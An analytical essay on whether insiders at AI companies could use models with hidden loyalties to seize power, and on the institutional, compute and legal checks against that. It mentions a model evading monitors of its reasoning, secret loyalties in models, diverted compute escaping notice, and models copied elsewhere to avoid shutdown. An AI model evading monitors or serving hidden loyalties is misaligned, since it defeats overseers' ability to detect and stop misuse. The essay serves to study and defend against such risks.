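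According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. That would worry a sensible plotter, but reckless people sometimes attempt coups with poor odds. It also makes a secret loyalty in the model harder for honest colleagues to detect.

### Slow deployment and strong institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree that AI will suddenly overwhelm society. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harm come when people deploy AI. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

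Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides divide the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people adopt them early, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

This argument applies well to some routes to power. Davidson and his co-authors worry about a military that hands much of its fighting to AI systems with hidden loyalties. Armed forces buy equipment slowly and test it, so that route may take a decade or more and would give people outside the company many chances to object.

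The argument that slow adoption limits power applies less well to a sudden attack, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. For protection, they rely instead on resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery throughout society, and think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

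The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether seizing power is more like an attack or more like adoption. I think it is usually both. A few insiders might black out a city in a night, but the next month they would need police officers to follow their orders and banks to accept their payments. Slow institutions protect much better against this second stage than against the initial attack.

The two sides also differ about how hard AI is to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, employers can supervise their models more easily, but a disloyal insider can too, and he would have little reason to fear the model he was using.

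### Knowing what to do with it

Britain had tanks before it had a good way to use them, and insiders could have the same problem with AI. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear as its models reach log-perplexities of 0.68 to 0.70. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki said the company doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Armies can practise in exercises, but a small group can't rehearse taking over a country without attracting attention, so it would be relying on plans never tested against real opponents. A sufficiently capable model might help by planning, simulating the response and adjusting quickly. How much this would help is unknown, because a model's performance on a test with clear rules is weak evidence of how it would do against people trying to mislead it.

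The insiders' opponents would also lack an established doctrine. Police and intelligence agencies know how to watch for disloyal officers, but they have little experience with a threat that might consist of five people and a data centre.

### Force, authority and computing power

Skilled labour is the complementary asset that AI is most likely to supply. AI can write software, study an opponent's weaknesses and draft thousands of messages, and it may soon replace many of the specialists a plot would have needed. Physical force is much harder for it to supply. A model can design a drone, but somebody has to build, fuel and position it, and suppliers and neighbours might notice if a factory started producing weapons. This limit will weaken if armies and factories come to depend on machines controlled by software.

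Insiders at an AI company can't manufacture legal authority, because it consists of other people accepting that an order is valid. If a hacker sends a forged order from a minister's account, officials may follow it for an hour, but they will stop once the minister denies it on television. Insiders would have a better chance if they helped someone who already has authority, such as a president who wants to ignore an election result. He can supply the legal claim and the troops while they do the work that his own officials refuse to do.

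The most direct way for colleagues to limit insiders is to cut off their computing power. A model runs on chips in known buildings, which often belong to another company and need a great deal of electricity. If the people there notice what is happening, they can shut the model down, unless the insiders have copied it elsewhere. OpenAI has a central system called Control Room that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. The company also briefly paused the training of its most capable systems in autumn 2026, but its leaders ordered that pause. A system like Control Room is much less help if the person in charge of it is part of the plot.

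Insiders could probably use only a small share of a company's computing power in secret. If the company's computers can run a million copies of a model at once, insiders who divert 1% get 10,000 copies. That is a large staff for a plot, but it may look like an ordinary research project in the records. The company can catch them only if somebody independent checks what the copies are doing.

A government can cut off computing power too, by seizing a data centre or ordering a utility to disconnect it. But the government has to know something is wrong and act before the insiders have gained influence over the officials who would give the order.

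### Current legal checks

The law constrains companies more reliably than it constrains insiders plotting a coup. Hacking, bribery and attempts to overthrow a government are already crimes, which deters most people and gives colleagues a reason to report anyone who tries. But plotters who succeed can decide whether to enforce the law. Checks therefore have to expose unusual behaviour early, while courts and police are still independent.

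In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary and not legally enforceable. It could still help, depending on what the auditors can see. To catch disloyal insiders, they would need records of who used unreleased models and for what, and the right to inspect how the company trained those models.

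California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report certain dangers. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of harms such as help with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developer's control, so it may not cover a model that obeys a disloyal executive.

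Anthropic's move to the stock market adds the usual duties of a listed company, such as independently audited accounts. Auditors mainly check finances, so they might notice a large unexplained computing bill but not a hidden instruction in a model.

The US government has also used blunter tools, restricting exports of advanced chips and designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cost a company government business. Kapoor and Narayanan call the designation a worrying example of state control and would prefer ordinary legislation. They say the federal government has yet to take concrete action on the auditing and transparency rules that many people on both sides of the debate support.

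More government control wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. Davidson and his co-authors count heads of state and military officials among the people who might use AI to seize power. If a government took over the leading laboratory, the head of that government might gain the same private access to its models that people now fear a chief executive could have. A legislature or court with its own technical staff would be a better check on either leader, provided it could see what the models were doing.
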